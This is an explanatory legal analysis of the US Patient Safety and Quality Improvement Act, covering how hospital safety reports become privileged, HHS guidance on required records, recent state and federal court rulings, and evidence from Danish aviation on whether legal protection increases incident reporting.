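Participation is voluntary. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the Federal Register final rule that put the Act into effect, describes a programme without federal funding. Within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists the PSOs and the Office for Civil Rights enforces confidentiality.

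An organisation becomes a PSO largely by certifying that it meets the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), although HHS can inspect it later. Improving patient safety must be the PSO's main activity, its staff must include licensed or certified medical professionals, and it must have contracts with at least two providers in every 24-month period. A hospital group can set up its own PSO if it keeps the PSO's files separate from the rest of the business.

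Health insurers cannot run a patient safety organization (PSO). Bodies that license, accredit or regulate providers, or that run mandatory reporting systems, cannot either, although a separate unit of such a body may apply to become one under strict conditions. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports for a similar reason.

A PSO's listing lasts three years. AHRQ removed MedExpress PSO, part of an urgent care company, when its listing expired in December 2025. Material that providers sent to a PSO while it was listed stays protected after the PSO leaves the list, but reports they send afterward may not be privileged.

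The hospital's side of the arrangement is its patient safety evaluation system, which the U.S. Code defines as "the collection, management, or analysis of information for reporting to or by" a PSO. The system could be a database, a committee's files or both. HHS recommends a written policy describing it but does not require one. A hospital without a policy may struggle to prove to a judge that a document was ever in the system.

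### How information becomes protected

The Act protects "patient safety work product", which can include data, reports, memos, analyses and spoken statements. Most of it qualifies because a provider prepared it for a PSO and reported it to that PSO. The information must also be able to improve safety or the quality of care.

Read literally, the statute would leave a report unprotected until the PSO received it. HHS feared that hospitals would then rush to send everything, so its rule protects information as soon as the hospital documents that the information is in its evaluation system for reporting to a PSO and records the date it entered. Hospitals can also use "functional reporting", which gives the PSO access to information in the hospital's system so that nobody has to send it separately.

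The privilege also protects a PSO's own work, such as its analysis of similar errors at 20 hospitals. It covers the "deliberations or analysis" of a hospital's evaluation system, and the fact that the hospital reported something. Under HHS's reading, a committee's discussion of whether to report an error is protected even if it decides not to. Some courts have overlooked this part of the definition, as Faben and colleagues complain.

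### What the Act leaves out

The Act excludes from the privilege a patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, and "any other original patient or provider record". It also excludes information that a provider collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system. Sending such information, or a copy of it, to a PSO does not make it privileged. The chairman of the Senate's health committee said in 2005 that information then available to plaintiffs' lawyers would remain available. The U.S. Supreme Court had read the highway statute in much the same way in *Pierce County*.

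A hospital may not know at first whether it will need a document for another purpose. The "drop-out" rule lets it remove information from the evaluation system if it has not yet reported the information to the PSO and it records the removal and the date. The information then loses its protection, and the hospital can, for example, give it to a state regulator. HHS expects hospitals to decide case by case whether to remove information.

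The rule does not apply to an analysis carried out inside the system, so a hospital that needs to give a regulator a similar analysis must do a new one from unprotected records. The rule also seems hard to use with functional reporting, because if the PSO has access to a document from the moment it enters the system, the hospital has probably already reported it and can no longer take it out.

### Privilege and confidentiality

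The Act imposes two restrictions. The privilege stops courts, agencies and professional disciplinary bodies from demanding work product or admitting it as evidence, and blocks freedom-of-information requests for it. It overrides any federal, state or local law to the contrary. The confidentiality duty stops those who hold the work product from disclosing it voluntarily. For example, it would forbid a hospital from giving its analysis to a newspaper, which the privilege alone would not prevent.

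Each restriction has its own exceptions, and many disclosures that the confidentiality duty allows leave the privilege in place. The main ones are:

| Who may receive work product | Condition | Effect on the privilege |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal court | A judge reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere | Lifted for that case |
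| A court hearing a reporter's claim of retaliation | The court issues a protective order | Lifted as far as the claim requires |
| Anyone | Every provider it identifies agrees in writing | Lifted for the agreed disclosure |
| Anyone | Nobody could identify the providers, reporters or patients from it | Lost for the material disclosed |
| The police | The person disclosing it reasonably believes that a crime occurred and that the police need it | Remains |
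| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | It concerns a product or activity that the FDA regulates | Remains |
| The hospital's accreditor | The hospital offers it voluntarily, and other identified providers agree or the hospital removes their names | Remains |
| Approved researchers, and the hospital's lawyers and accountants | They use it for research or for the hospital's business | Remains |

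"Provider" includes individual doctors and nurses as well as hospitals. A hospital that wants to publish a report to clear its name therefore needs written permission from every doctor and nurse the report identifies. The injured patient is not a provider, so the patient's permission is neither necessary nor sufficient.

PSOs may share reports with one another, and with other hospitals that report to them, after removing the names and other direct identifiers of providers and patients. The standard for public release is stricter. Unless a statistical expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small, the PSO must remove every date except the year and most locations smaller than a state. PSOs can also send reports to a privacy centre. According to HHS, the centre makes the data non-identifiable and supplies them for a national research database.

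Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product in breach of the Act faces a civil penalty. Congress set the maximum at $10,000 per violation, and HHS has since raised it by regulation to $11,000, with annual increases for inflation. Leaked work product stays privileged, so a plaintiff's lawyer who receives a stolen report cannot introduce it as evidence.

### The 2016 guidance on required records

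Hospitals must keep many safety records whether or not they work with a PSO. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires them to track harm to patients. Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia also ran systems for reporting such harm by November 2014.

HHS's guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) responded to two ways some providers appeared to be using the Act to avoid these duties. Some kept a required record only in the evaluation system and refused to show it to the regulator. Others made the record outside the system, put a copy inside, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged.

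HHS answered by reading "original provider record" broadly. A record that a public health or oversight rule requires is unprotected wherever the hospital keeps it. Suppose a state makes hospitals fill in and keep a form after every serious injury:

- If the hospital keeps the form only outside its evaluation system, the form is unprotected.
- If it puts a duplicate in the system for its PSO, the duplicate can be protected, but only while the original survives outside.
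- If it keeps the form only inside the system, the form is unprotected, and the hospital is misusing the system.
- If it takes facts from the form and analyses them inside the system, the analysis and the extracted facts are protected, but the form is not.

HHS acknowledged that it had changed its position on duplicates. It had earlier said that a copy in the evaluation system stayed protected even when the original was unavailable, which gave hospitals a reason to lose originals. Under the new interpretation, the copy is protected only while the original is available. This removes that incentive, and the remaining protection does little harm to plaintiffs because they can ask for the original.

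In a more contentious part of the guidance, HHS gave examples of documents that could be protected if no other rule required them and the provider prepared them "solely" for reporting to a PSO. A list of the staff present during an accident could qualify if the hospital made it for the PSO, but not if it was the ordinary rota. Witnesses' written accounts could also qualify, unless the hospital collected them to prepare for a claim.

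This is a sole-purpose test like the one in the railway safety rules, although the Patient Safety Act's definition of work product does not contain the word "solely". The test makes it harder for a hospital to hide ordinary business records. It also penalises a hospital for using one form for several purposes, which is the easiest way to get busy nurses to fill in the form. Medical Economics reported that organisations representing providers disagreed about the guidance.

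The test is hardest to apply when the outside duty is vague. Almost any incident report could help satisfy a general duty to track harm, whereas a rule that requires a particular form is easy to separate from voluntary reporting. HHS recognised this problem and advised hospitals to ask regulators what they needed and to document which records served which purpose.

### One overdose, four documents

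Suppose a doctor orders 1 milligram of a strong opioid for a patient recovering from surgery, and a nurse programs the infusion pump to deliver 10. The patient stops breathing. The staff revive the patient, who is left with brain damage.

The nurse records the dose and the emergency treatment in the patient's chart. The hospital sends the state the report required by state law. That evening the nurse also fills in the hospital's electronic incident form, describing the pump's confusing display and a staff shortage. Over the next month a committee does a root cause analysis to find out why the error happened.

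| Document | Status under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chart entry | Not protected | It is part of the medical record |
| State-mandated report | Not protected | An outside rule requires it, though state law may keep it confidential |
| Incident form | **Disputed** | It depends on why the hospital collects the form and whether another rule requires it |
| Root cause analysis | Usually protected | The committee prepared it for the PSO, or it is analysis within the evaluation system |

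The hospital has its strongest claim to privilege for the incident form if the nurse entered it directly into the evaluation system, the hospital collects such forms only for its PSO, and it meets its outside duties with other records. The form would then be privileged as soon as the hospital documented its entry into the system. The claim is weaker if the hospital's insurance department uses the same form to prepare for claims. It is weaker still in a state like Kentucky, where HHS notes that hospitals must keep incident investigation reports, because a plaintiff could argue that the form is one of those reports. Courts have disagreed about such forms, and *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a review by HHS's inspector general, found that uncertainty about legal protection makes some hospitals reluctant to share data.

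The root cause analysis is more likely to be protected because the Act names such analyses as an example of work product, but federal protection can depend on the state. Maine requires hospitals to send the state their root cause analyses of the most serious events, so under HHS's reading those analyses would not be federal work product. Maine law makes them confidential and privileged instead.

The incident form matters most if a pharmacist notices the wrong setting before the pump starts. The chart might then not mention the error, and the state might not require a report. The form could be the only record, and the hospital would have a good claim that filing it was voluntary. If another patient later dies because of the same confusing display, the family will want to use the form to show that the hospital knew about the danger. They could question the pharmacist under oath, but only if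 they first learned of the near miss.

### The five-party test

Assume that the hospital did collect the nurse's incident form solely for its PSO, so that the form is work product.

The patient's lawyers cannot obtain the form or use it at trial, but they can get the chart, have an expert examine it, and question the nurse under oath about what happened.

A journalist cannot get the form through a freedom-of-information request, even from a public hospital. If an employee leaks it, HHS can fine the employee. The penalty may also cover the journalist, though a fine for publishing a true story would raise serious First Amendment questions.

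A state health department or nursing board cannot demand the form either, although it can demand the chart and the mandatory report. HHS can require work product to enforce the Act's confidentiality rules or federal patient privacy rules, or to decide whether a PSO should stay listed, but not to judge a patient's care. In aviation, the regulator usually reads the report and promises not to punish the person who made it, whereas here the regulator usually does not see the report. This protects the nurse better, but it leaves the repair to a PSO, which can recommend a different pump but cannot order anyone to switch. The hospital could choose to tell the FDA about the display.

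Prosecutors face a stricter test than under the aviation rules. To get the form, a prosecutor would need a judge to read it and find evidence of a crime that the chart and the witnesses could not supply. But the hospital may give the form to the police without asking a judge if it reasonably believes that the overdose was a crime and that the police need the form.

The nurse has the least protection from the hospital. Under HHS's rules, showing the form to managers is not a disclosure, because they belong to the same organisation as the nurse. The Act forbids the hospital to dismiss the nurse, or refuse them a promotion, for reporting in good faith. A nurse punished for reporting can sue for reinstatement and back pay. A state-run hospital cannot claim the privilege unless it or the state has agreed to face such suits. But unlike the European aviation regulation, the Act does not protect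 the people whose mistakes a report reveals, so the hospital could apparently still dismiss the nurse for the overdose, or discipline a colleague named on the form.

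## How courts have narrowed, and sometimes widened, the patient safety privilege

Hospitals and patients fight most over documents like the nurse's incident form from the opioid overdose. In December 2025 Kentucky's highest court held that a similar form was not privileged under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, although the hospital said it had sent the form to its PSO. Three months later a Pennsylvania appeals court held that the same Act protected three documents that a hospital had never sent to a PSO.

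The results could differ so much partly because a hospital can claim the privilege by two routes. The reporting route covers documents the hospital prepared for a PSO and sent to it. The deliberations route covers analysis within the hospital's evaluation system, even if no PSO ever sees it. The outcome of most of the lawsuits depends on how broadly a judge reads the Act's exclusion of original and separate records, and how much the hospital has to prove.

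### Records the state already requires

Luvetta Goff died in January 2011 after complications in elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse wrote a report the same day. Hospital staff could file incident reports only through a web database supplied by the hospital's patient safety organization (PSO), which received the reports automatically every 45 days. When Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report, the surgeons argued that it was privileged because it existed only in that system.

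Kentucky's Court of Appeals thought the privilege covered only documents containing "self-examining analysis". Justice Scott (2014), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, rejected that limit because it came from a case about a different privilege, and that case had relied on a Senate report about a bill that never became law. But the surgeons claiming the privilege did no better under the test Scott proposed.

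Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and this hospital did not appear to have kept one anywhere else. Scott reasoned that Congress had not meant to let a hospital gain a federal privilege for required information by storing it only in a PSO's database. The trial judge should therefore read the nurse's report privately, pick out whatever an incident report would normally contain, and give that to the estate. Two other justices adopted this reasoning and a fourth agreed only with the result, so the opinion did not bind later courts.

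Justice Abramson's dissent makes one of the best cases for the hospitals. She agreed that the estate was entitled to the incident report that Kentucky law required, but argued that it should come from the hospital's own records. If the hospital had never written one, state law might allow the estate to demand that it do so. She objected to judges searching the files a hospital had prepared for its PSO, because they usually lack the medical training to know what an incident report normally contains, and because the same reasoning would let them extract anything that belonged in any other required record. In her view, joining a PSO should not excuse a hospital from state law or expose it to more liability than it had before.

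A report written years later is a poor substitute for one written the same day, which weakens this solution. Goff had been dead for more than three and a half years when the court ruled.

The court returned to the problem two years later, after Eva Agee died following keyhole surgery. Her husband asked the hospital for every kind of report about her, from incident reports to root cause analyses. The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce everything except documents kept for the "sole purpose" of disclosure to a PSO. Justice Keller (2016), in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, set that order aside and looked for a middle ground between the two opinions in *Tibbs*. Keller objected that Abramson had not explained how a patient would demand a missing report, or how a court would enforce the demand. The new procedure works in stages:

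1. The hospital must prove that it met the state's record-keeping and reporting requirements. If it does, the judge has no reason to look inside its evaluation system.
2. If the hospital cannot prove this, the judge may read the documents in the system privately. The patient's side must then show what information the required reports usually contain.
3. The judge releases that information, and the rest stays privileged.

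All seven justices agreed with the outcome, including the dissenter in *Tibbs*, by then called Justice Hughes. Hughes wrote that HHS's 2016 guidance had settled, in patients' favour, the "thorny question" of required records that exist only in the evaluation system.

Under Keller's procedure, a hospital is fairly safe if it writes one record for the state and another for its PSO. But a busy nurse may have to describe the same event twice, and the hospital has an incentive to keep the state's version short.

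### The Kentucky ruling of December 2025

Marietta Jones entered a Baptist Health hospital in Paducah in May 2022 with symptoms of liver disease, which had left her in an altered mental state. She fell while a caregiver was walking her to the bathroom. The next day staff found that she had broken her hip. Jones could not remember the fall, and the trial judge found that her medical record did not explain where or how it happened.

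Jones sued for negligence and asked for the incident reports. The hospital identified an eight-page incident report and a 40-page root cause analysis, and refused to produce either. The trial judge thought the law required the hospital to prepare both. He ordered it to hand over the whole incident report and the factual parts of the analysis, since she could not find those facts in her medical record.

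In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, Justice Bisig (2025) protected the entire root cause analysis but not the incident report. The hospital's director of patient safety had sworn that staff prepared the analysis for a patient safety organization (PSO) and sent it there. The Act protects "reports" and "analyses" as whole documents, with no exception for the facts in them, even when a patient needs those facts for a lawsuit. The plaintiff, Jones, could still question witnesses under oath and request other records.

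The director had sworn that the incident report went to the PSO too, but Bisig looked at why the hospital had created it. A Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to have "effective procedures for tracking incidents". To comply, hospital policy required nurses to complete a "SAFE Report" before the end of any shift in which a patient fell. The director had called the incident report a SAFE Report, and it was dated the day of the fall. The hospital had also told the court that the report documented the circumstances of the fall. The justices concluded that the hospital had created it because of the state's requirement.

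The hospital argued that the regulation did not cover falls, because its examples were transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors. Bisig answered that these were only examples. That reading of "incidents" is reasonable, but under it a general duty to track harm removes the federal privilege from almost any incident form. The regulation requires a hospital to have a tracking procedure but not the particular form this hospital used, so much of the case against the privilege rested on the hospital's own policy.

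Bisig also rejected a privilege claim under Kentucky's peer review law, which protects later evaluations of health workers' performance. A nurse's same-day account, which had "triggered" the root cause analysis, was not such an evaluation.

The result seems fair to Jones, who had few other ways to learn what happened. The right course for other Kentucky hospitals is less clear. Under *Clouse*, a hospital that kept a separate tracking record could argue that it made its more detailed form only for the PSO. But a judge who follows *Kitchen* will also look at the hospital's policies, and a policy requiring nurses to complete the detailed form after every fall may defeat that argument.

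### When no state rule requires the report

In an earlier Illinois case, Walgreens faced no such requirement. The state's professional regulator sought the company's reports on medication errors by three pharmacists, arguing that Walgreens might have created or used them for purposes other than reporting to its PSO. Walgreens swore that it had sent the reports to a PSO and had no other incident reports about medication errors. In 2012, the Illinois Appellate Court held that the reports were privileged.

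In *Tibbs*, Scott distinguished that ruling because the Illinois court had not identified any law requiring Walgreens to create or file such reports. A pharmacy could therefore withhold its only record of an error from a regulator, while a hospital using much the same reporting system had to share the facts with a patient's family. The Act allows this difference because it leaves states' record-keeping rules in force, so a state that wants access to medication-error reports can require pharmacies to keep them.

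### Florida's constitutional right to incident records

In 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to records of any "adverse medical incident". The definition covers negligence and any other act or failure that "caused or could have caused" injury or death, so it includes near misses. It also covers incidents that a hospital's peer review or risk management committee has examined.

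Amendment 7 directly conflicts with the Act. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a patient suing for malpractice asked for adverse-incident reports, and the hospital claimed they were patient safety work product. The Florida Supreme Court ordered disclosure. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (2024), the Florida court compared the amendment to the state record-keeping requirements that Congress had left in place. Because state law required hospitals to keep the records and show them to patients, a hospital could not make them privileged by putting them in its evaluation system.

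The best argument for this reading is that the Act says it does not limit a hospital's record-keeping duties or the discovery of information that exists separately. But a hospital's duty to keep certain records is different from a patient's right to see all its records of a mistake. Congress made the privilege apply despite any contrary state law, and under this reading a state could defeat that clause by requiring hospitals to disclose everything. The Florida decision seems to protect hospitals much less than Congress promised, while giving patients more access than they needed to preserve their old rights.

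The privilege has survived in Florida for lawsuits by people who aren't patients. In *Shands Teaching Hospital v. Beylotte* (2023), a Florida appeal court protected a hospital's report about a visitor who slipped and fell, reasoning that patients could slip in the same common areas. A visitor would also find it hard to rely on Amendment 7, because the amendment gives its right to patients.

### Whether a document can have two purposes

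Hospitals usually collect safety information for more than one reason. Under the sole-purpose test, a hospital that sent its patient safety organization (PSO) a report about a surgeon's error would lose the privilege if managers also used it to decide whether the surgeon needed training.

The leading case on that test began as an employment dispute. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, dismissed Dr Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. Loux alleged discrimination and asked for records of other doctors who had made errors but kept their jobs. BayCare refused to produce its "quality files" and "referral logs".

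When a complaint about a doctor involved safety, BayCare's customer service department sent it to a quality coordinator, who logged it. The system then opened a quality file. The coordinator described the event there, asked department heads whether the doctor had departed from the standard of care, and noted any corrective steps. If the problem was serious enough, the coordinator sent it to another department, which reported to a patient safety organization (PSO). BayCare kept the files in an electronic database, but several teams also used them for risk management and peer review.

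A magistrate judge thought the files and logs were privileged. The district judge disagreed and ordered BayCare to produce them, because the company had not kept them solely for a PSO. He also thought Florida's peer review law required some of the information, and he worried that Loux could not conduct proper discovery without the files.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed the district court. The judges noted that the Act's definition of work product does not include the word "solely." HHS's 2008 rule also allows a hospital to use work product internally for any purpose, including disciplinary decisions, which it could hardly do if every internal use destroyed the privilege. The judges traced the sole-purpose test to a short reference in HHS's 2016 guidance. They held that the guidance was not law and that it contradicted the 2008 rule, which was legally binding.

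Kentucky's judges relied on the 2016 guidance in both *Clouse* and *Kitchen* to decide which required records fall outside the privilege. In *Tibbs*, Scott had also given HHS's views special weight under a doctrine that the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Another court could therefore reject the guidance on required records as well, but it would still have to explain why a state-mandated form was not an "original provider record", words that come from the Act itself.

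The railway safety rules and Pennsylvania's patient safety statute both contain the word "solely". Its absence from the federal Act is a strong reason to think Congress chose differently, and the Eleventh Circuit found that most courts to consider the point had agreed. In 2016, for example, a federal judge in Kansas protected a retailer's records even though the retailer also used the data for state-required quality improvement.

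BayCare won in large part because of how it kept its records. Florida required it to report certain serious injuries within 15 days and to supply the minutes of formal peer review meetings. BayCare made separate documents for both and said it had never used anything from the database to meet an outside requirement. The judges cited *Clouse* with approval on this point. BayCare would probably have had a strong case under Kentucky's procedure too, so the two courts disagree less than their language suggests.

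They also did not have to reject *Charles*, because the patient in that case had relied on Amendment 7, while Loux had not claimed that Florida law gave her a right to the records. A patient in Florida state court may thus obtain records that a doctor in federal court cannot.

Loux's best argument was that withholding the files was unfair, because BayCare held the evidence about the doctors it had allegedly treated less harshly, and she could not easily prove discrimination without it. The Eleventh Circuit replied that every privilege makes some cases harder to prove, and that Congress had already weighed that drawback. Loux could still request unprotected records and question the people who decided to dismiss her. If BayCare used the files to argue that the other doctors' errors were different, it might have to disclose the parts it used to her.

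Even with that safeguard, the ruling gives employers a considerable advantage. A hospital can read a safety file, use it to discipline a doctor, and then refuse to produce it when the doctor sues. HHS may have wanted hospitals to correct poor performance, but a doctor who sees a colleague disciplined this way has a reason not to report.

The judges stressed that they had not declared any document privileged. They sent the case back with instructions for the district judge to examine the documents separately and decide whether each one reflected identification, deliberations or analysis in the evaluation system, and if so, whether an exclusion applied. A description of an event that a coordinator copied into a quality file could have a weaker claim to privilege than the coordinator's opinion of the event.

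### What a hospital has to prove

Whether a form is work product depends largely on how and why the hospital made it, so a judge cannot tell just by reading it. Hospitals usually supply this information in a sworn statement from a manager. Courts have differed over how closely to question these statements.

In Pennsylvania, a hospital claiming the privilege must first produce facts that support it. The patient has to show that disclosure would not violate the privilege only after the hospital has met that burden, so a hospital that offers too few facts loses even if the patient offers none. The state's Superior Court applied this rule in *Ungurian v. Beyzman* (2020) and ruled against the hospital. Carlton Fields' *Pennsylvania Court Sets Out New Work Product Privilege Considerations* describes hospitals as torn between investigating an injury thoroughly and protecting themselves from the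 lawsuit that may follow.

The same court read the privilege more broadly in *Boyle v. Main Line Health* (2025), holding that analysis done within an evaluation system qualifies under the deliberations route whether or not the hospital reports it to a PSO. The hospital had cited the Act only in general terms when it listed the documents it was withholding, but the majority allowed it to rely on any part of the definition. Judge Lane dissented, saying the hospital had raised the deliberations route too late, only when it asked the trial judge to reconsider. The law firm Barley considers the decision a departure from *Ungurian*.

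New York's first appellate ruling on the Act reached the opposite result. Richard Adams, a nursing assistant in a secure psychiatric unit run by Bassett Healthcare Network, reported unsafe conditions in June 2022. Bassett later dismissed him, and he sued for retaliation under New York law. He asked for two reports from Bassett's electronic system, one he had written and one a security worker had written after the incident that led to Adams's dismissal.

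In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network*, Justice Corcoran (2026) ordered Bassett to produce two disputed reports. A Bassett vice president had described the reporting system in a sworn statement. Staff used it for medication reactions, near misses, falls, employee injuries and other events. Corcoran noted that the statement did not mention the two reports, let alone prove that a patient safety organization had received them. Printed text on the forms called them confidential quality assurance material, but that did not show that anyone had used these reports for that purpose.

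According to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), Bassett had relied only on the deliberations route, which does not require a hospital to report anything. The criticism is right about the Act, and Corcoran quoted only the definition of the reporting route. But Bassett might have lost anyway, because a worker's first account of a danger is not obviously "deliberations or analysis", and the vice president's statement did not connect the two accounts to any analysis.

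The Corcoran court also thought it "doubtful" that the Act applied to a claim under state law. This is hard to accept, because Congress expressly protected work product in state civil proceedings. Wilson Elser suggests that the parties had not argued the point. The court did not decide a harder question, whether letting an employer withhold a whistleblower's own report would violate public policy.

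The Illinois Appellate Court gave more weight to an unanswered sworn statement when it upheld the privilege in *Daley v. Teruel* in 2018. The trial judge had circled passages in a hospital's documents and ordered the hospital to produce them. The hospital refused and accepted a finding of "friendly contempt", which allowed it to appeal at once. According to the law firm Katten, the patient's side never tried to rebut the hospital's sworn statements.

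Another Illinois dispute concerns a "Quality Related Event" report at Adventist GlenOaks Hospital. Quenique Bennett went to the emergency department after a seizure, and a doctor read her brain scan as normal. An MRI nine hours later showed a blocked artery. She had had a massive stroke, which left her unable to walk and in need of constant care. Her guardian, Deloris Washington, sued.

*Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report*, an American Medical Association (AMA) article by Henry, describes a case in which the trial judge protected most of the documents Washington wanted but ordered the hospital to produce the event report. The judge called it "just a standard incident report", partly because the hospital had created it on the day of the event. The AMA asked the Illinois Appellate Court to reverse the ruling, arguing that the Act covers the report that starts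 an inquiry as well as the analysis that follows, and that a hospital can use work product for several purposes. If reports can lose protection because they were written promptly, hospitals will have a reason to wait until people remember less.

That last argument is persuasive. Nurses can write a report for a PSO within the hour, so the date is weak evidence of why they wrote it. In *Kitchen*, Bisig also relied on the date, but had better evidence in the hospital's policy and the state regulation.

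The AMA's brief is less convincing when it says the judge had to accept the hospital's sworn statement because Washington had not contradicted it. In that statement, the hospital said it had put the report in its evaluation system with the "intention of ultimately" sending it to a PSO. A patient who has never seen the report or the system can rarely disprove such an intention. Courts can reduce this disadvantage by comparing a hospital's claim with its policies and its own descriptions of the document, as the Kentucky justices did.

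### When the mistake did not involve treatment

Some events that hospitals investigate have little to do with medical care. In October 2018 Tiffany Griffin lost a pregnancy at 18 weeks and underwent a procedure at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. She and Chad Greaves, the father, arranged for a funeral home to cremate the remains. Five days after they received the ashes, a hospital vice president called to say that the ashes were probably of the placenta and that the hospital still had the remains.

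The couple sued for emotional distress and other harm. The hospital withheld four documents: a cause analysis, two internal reports that described the problem and recommended action, and a report it had filed with a state patient safety system. The hospital relied on both the federal Act and Pennsylvania's patient safety statute.

In *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Judge Beck (2026) wrote for two of the three judges. All three agreed that the state statute did not apply, because it covers events in the "clinical care of a patient" and the mistake happened after Griffin's treatment. The hospital's belief that it had to report the event could not change that. Otherwise, a hospital could make any embarrassing document privileged by calling its subject a patient safety incident.

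The hospital had dropped its claim of federal privilege for the report it filed with the state, so it had to produce that report. This result is uncomfortable for hospitals because a safety officer who is unsure whether an event is reportable may file a report to be safe, then learn years later that the law did not require the report and therefore does not protect it.

Beck held that the federal Act did protect the other three documents under the deliberations route. The hospital had not reported them to its PSO, but it had kept them exclusively in its evaluation system, and the judges read them and found analysis in them. The Act does not require a link to a particular patient's care. The court observed that the same failure to track tissue could delay a diagnosis if a hospital lost a possibly cancerous sample, and it cited the Florida ruling about the visitor's fall for the same idea.

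Judge Murray (2026), in *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital*, dissented on the three documents. Staff had taken the remains straight to the morgue, and hospital policy barred anyone from testing them without Griffin's permission. Murray therefore rejected the comparison with a lost cancer sample, because no test result or diagnosis depended on where the remains were. Murray also thought the majority was inconsistent, because it refused to treat the hospital's own label as decisive for the state claim but relied heavily on a manager's description of the documents for the federal one.

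The majority's reading fits the Act's wording better. The condition that information "could result in improved patient safety" applies only to the reporting route, not to the deliberations route. Beck also answered that the morgue belonged to the pathology department, so the hospital was investigating a department that also handled patients' tissue. But Murray is right that accepting a very general connection to safety would extend the privilege to nearly every hospital investigation, including one into a lost wedding ring if the same staff also looked after medicines.

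A stronger objection is that the privilege was not leading the hospital to share what it learned. The hospital wrote its cause analysis in October 2018, and in June 2024 a manager swore that the hospital had still not sent any of the three documents to its PSO, so other hospitals could not learn from them. The deliberations route can still improve safety within that hospital, and it gives staff room to decide what is worth reporting. But if a hospital can keep the privilege indefinitely without reporting, the privilege produces less of the shared learning Congress intended.

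### What each side stands to lose

Hospitals complain most about uncertainty. A nurse filling in a form cannot predict whether a judge will treat it as a required record, an analysis or a routine business document. The answer may depend on a state regulation the nurse has never read or on a manager's sworn statement written years later. The Supreme Court warned against this kind of uncertainty in *Upjohn*. Congress intended one national system, but hospitals in different states now get different protection.

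Patients reply that hospitals have created much of this uncertainty by using one form for everything. Before the Act, a Kentucky patient could obtain an incident report in a malpractice suit. The University of Kentucky Hospital then moved all such reports into its PSO's system. If the surgeons' argument had succeeded, that change of software would have ended the patient's right to obtain them. Patients also need these reports most when they cannot say what happened because they were unconscious or confused, as Jones was.

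Patients seem to have the stronger case for seeing the first factual account of an incident if the law already required the hospital to write one. Hospitals have the stronger case for keeping later analysis privileged, because staff may write less frankly if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read it. The Kentucky decisions come fairly close to that division, but they leave open to argument what a general record-keeping rule requires.

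More rulings are likely. The parents of a child who died have sued River Oaks Hospital in Louisiana, and the hospital has asked the state's Supreme Court to review lower courts' decisions in the case. The *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant-Petitioner* (August 2026) supports the request.

### Likely results for common documents

These predictions assume that a patient or employee asks for the document in a civil lawsuit. A state's peer review law may protect some documents that the federal Act does not.

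| Document | Likely result under the federal Act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chart or billing record | Not protected | The Act excludes it |
| Report that state law specifically requires | Not protected, wherever the hospital keeps it | HHS's guidance, followed by Keller |
| Same-day incident form where the state requires hospitals to track incidents | Probably not protected if the form serves that duty | Bisig found that the form existed because of the state's rule |
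| Incident form made for a PSO, with a separate record for the state | Probably protected if the hospital proves both facts | Keller would leave the evaluation system alone |
| Incident form that the hospital cannot show it sent to a PSO | Probably not protected unless it contains analysis | Corcoran required proof about the particular report |
| Root cause analysis prepared for a PSO and sent to it | Protected, including the facts in it | Bisig found no exception for facts |
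| Internal analysis never sent to a PSO | Protected in Pennsylvania, uncertain in New York | Beck did not require reporting, but Corcoran did |
| Safety analysis also used for discipline or peer review | Can be protected | The Eleventh Circuit rejected the sole-purpose test |
| Adverse-incident record requested by a patient in a Florida state court | Not protected | *Charles* gave effect to Amendment 7 |

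## Whether legal protection increases reporting and safety

People seem to report less when they expect a report to reach a prosecutor, a journalist or an employer looking for someone to punish. The evidence that a privilege against civil lawsuits makes them report more is much weaker, and the evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker still. None of the evidence is experimental, and most of it compares report counts before and after some event without a control group, so other changes at the time might explain the difference.

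### Denmark's 2001 law

In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information act forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. Christensen, who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that the number of reports in 1998 was half that in 1996. In 1998 the authority began discussing a new reporting system with the transport ministry.

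In 2001, Denmark's parliament unanimously passed a law that made reports confidential, barred prosecution based on them, and made it an offence not to report. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

The two figures count different things. The earlier 15 reports all appear to be losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The new law also required controllers to report less serious events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Reports of losses of separation alone rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

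Several other things could have produced that increase. Controllers now risked a fine for failing to report. Their employer, Naviair, set up a new investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, held briefings for controllers, let them report electronically and told them what had come of their reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that if a pilot reports a situation that a controller created, the law protects the controller only if the controller reports it too. A controller who suspects that a pilot will file a report therefore has good reason to file one.

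Pilots' reports rose by more than 75% after Denmark changed its reporting rules, according to the country's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reporting then levelled off, with the authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the legal protection together, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed.

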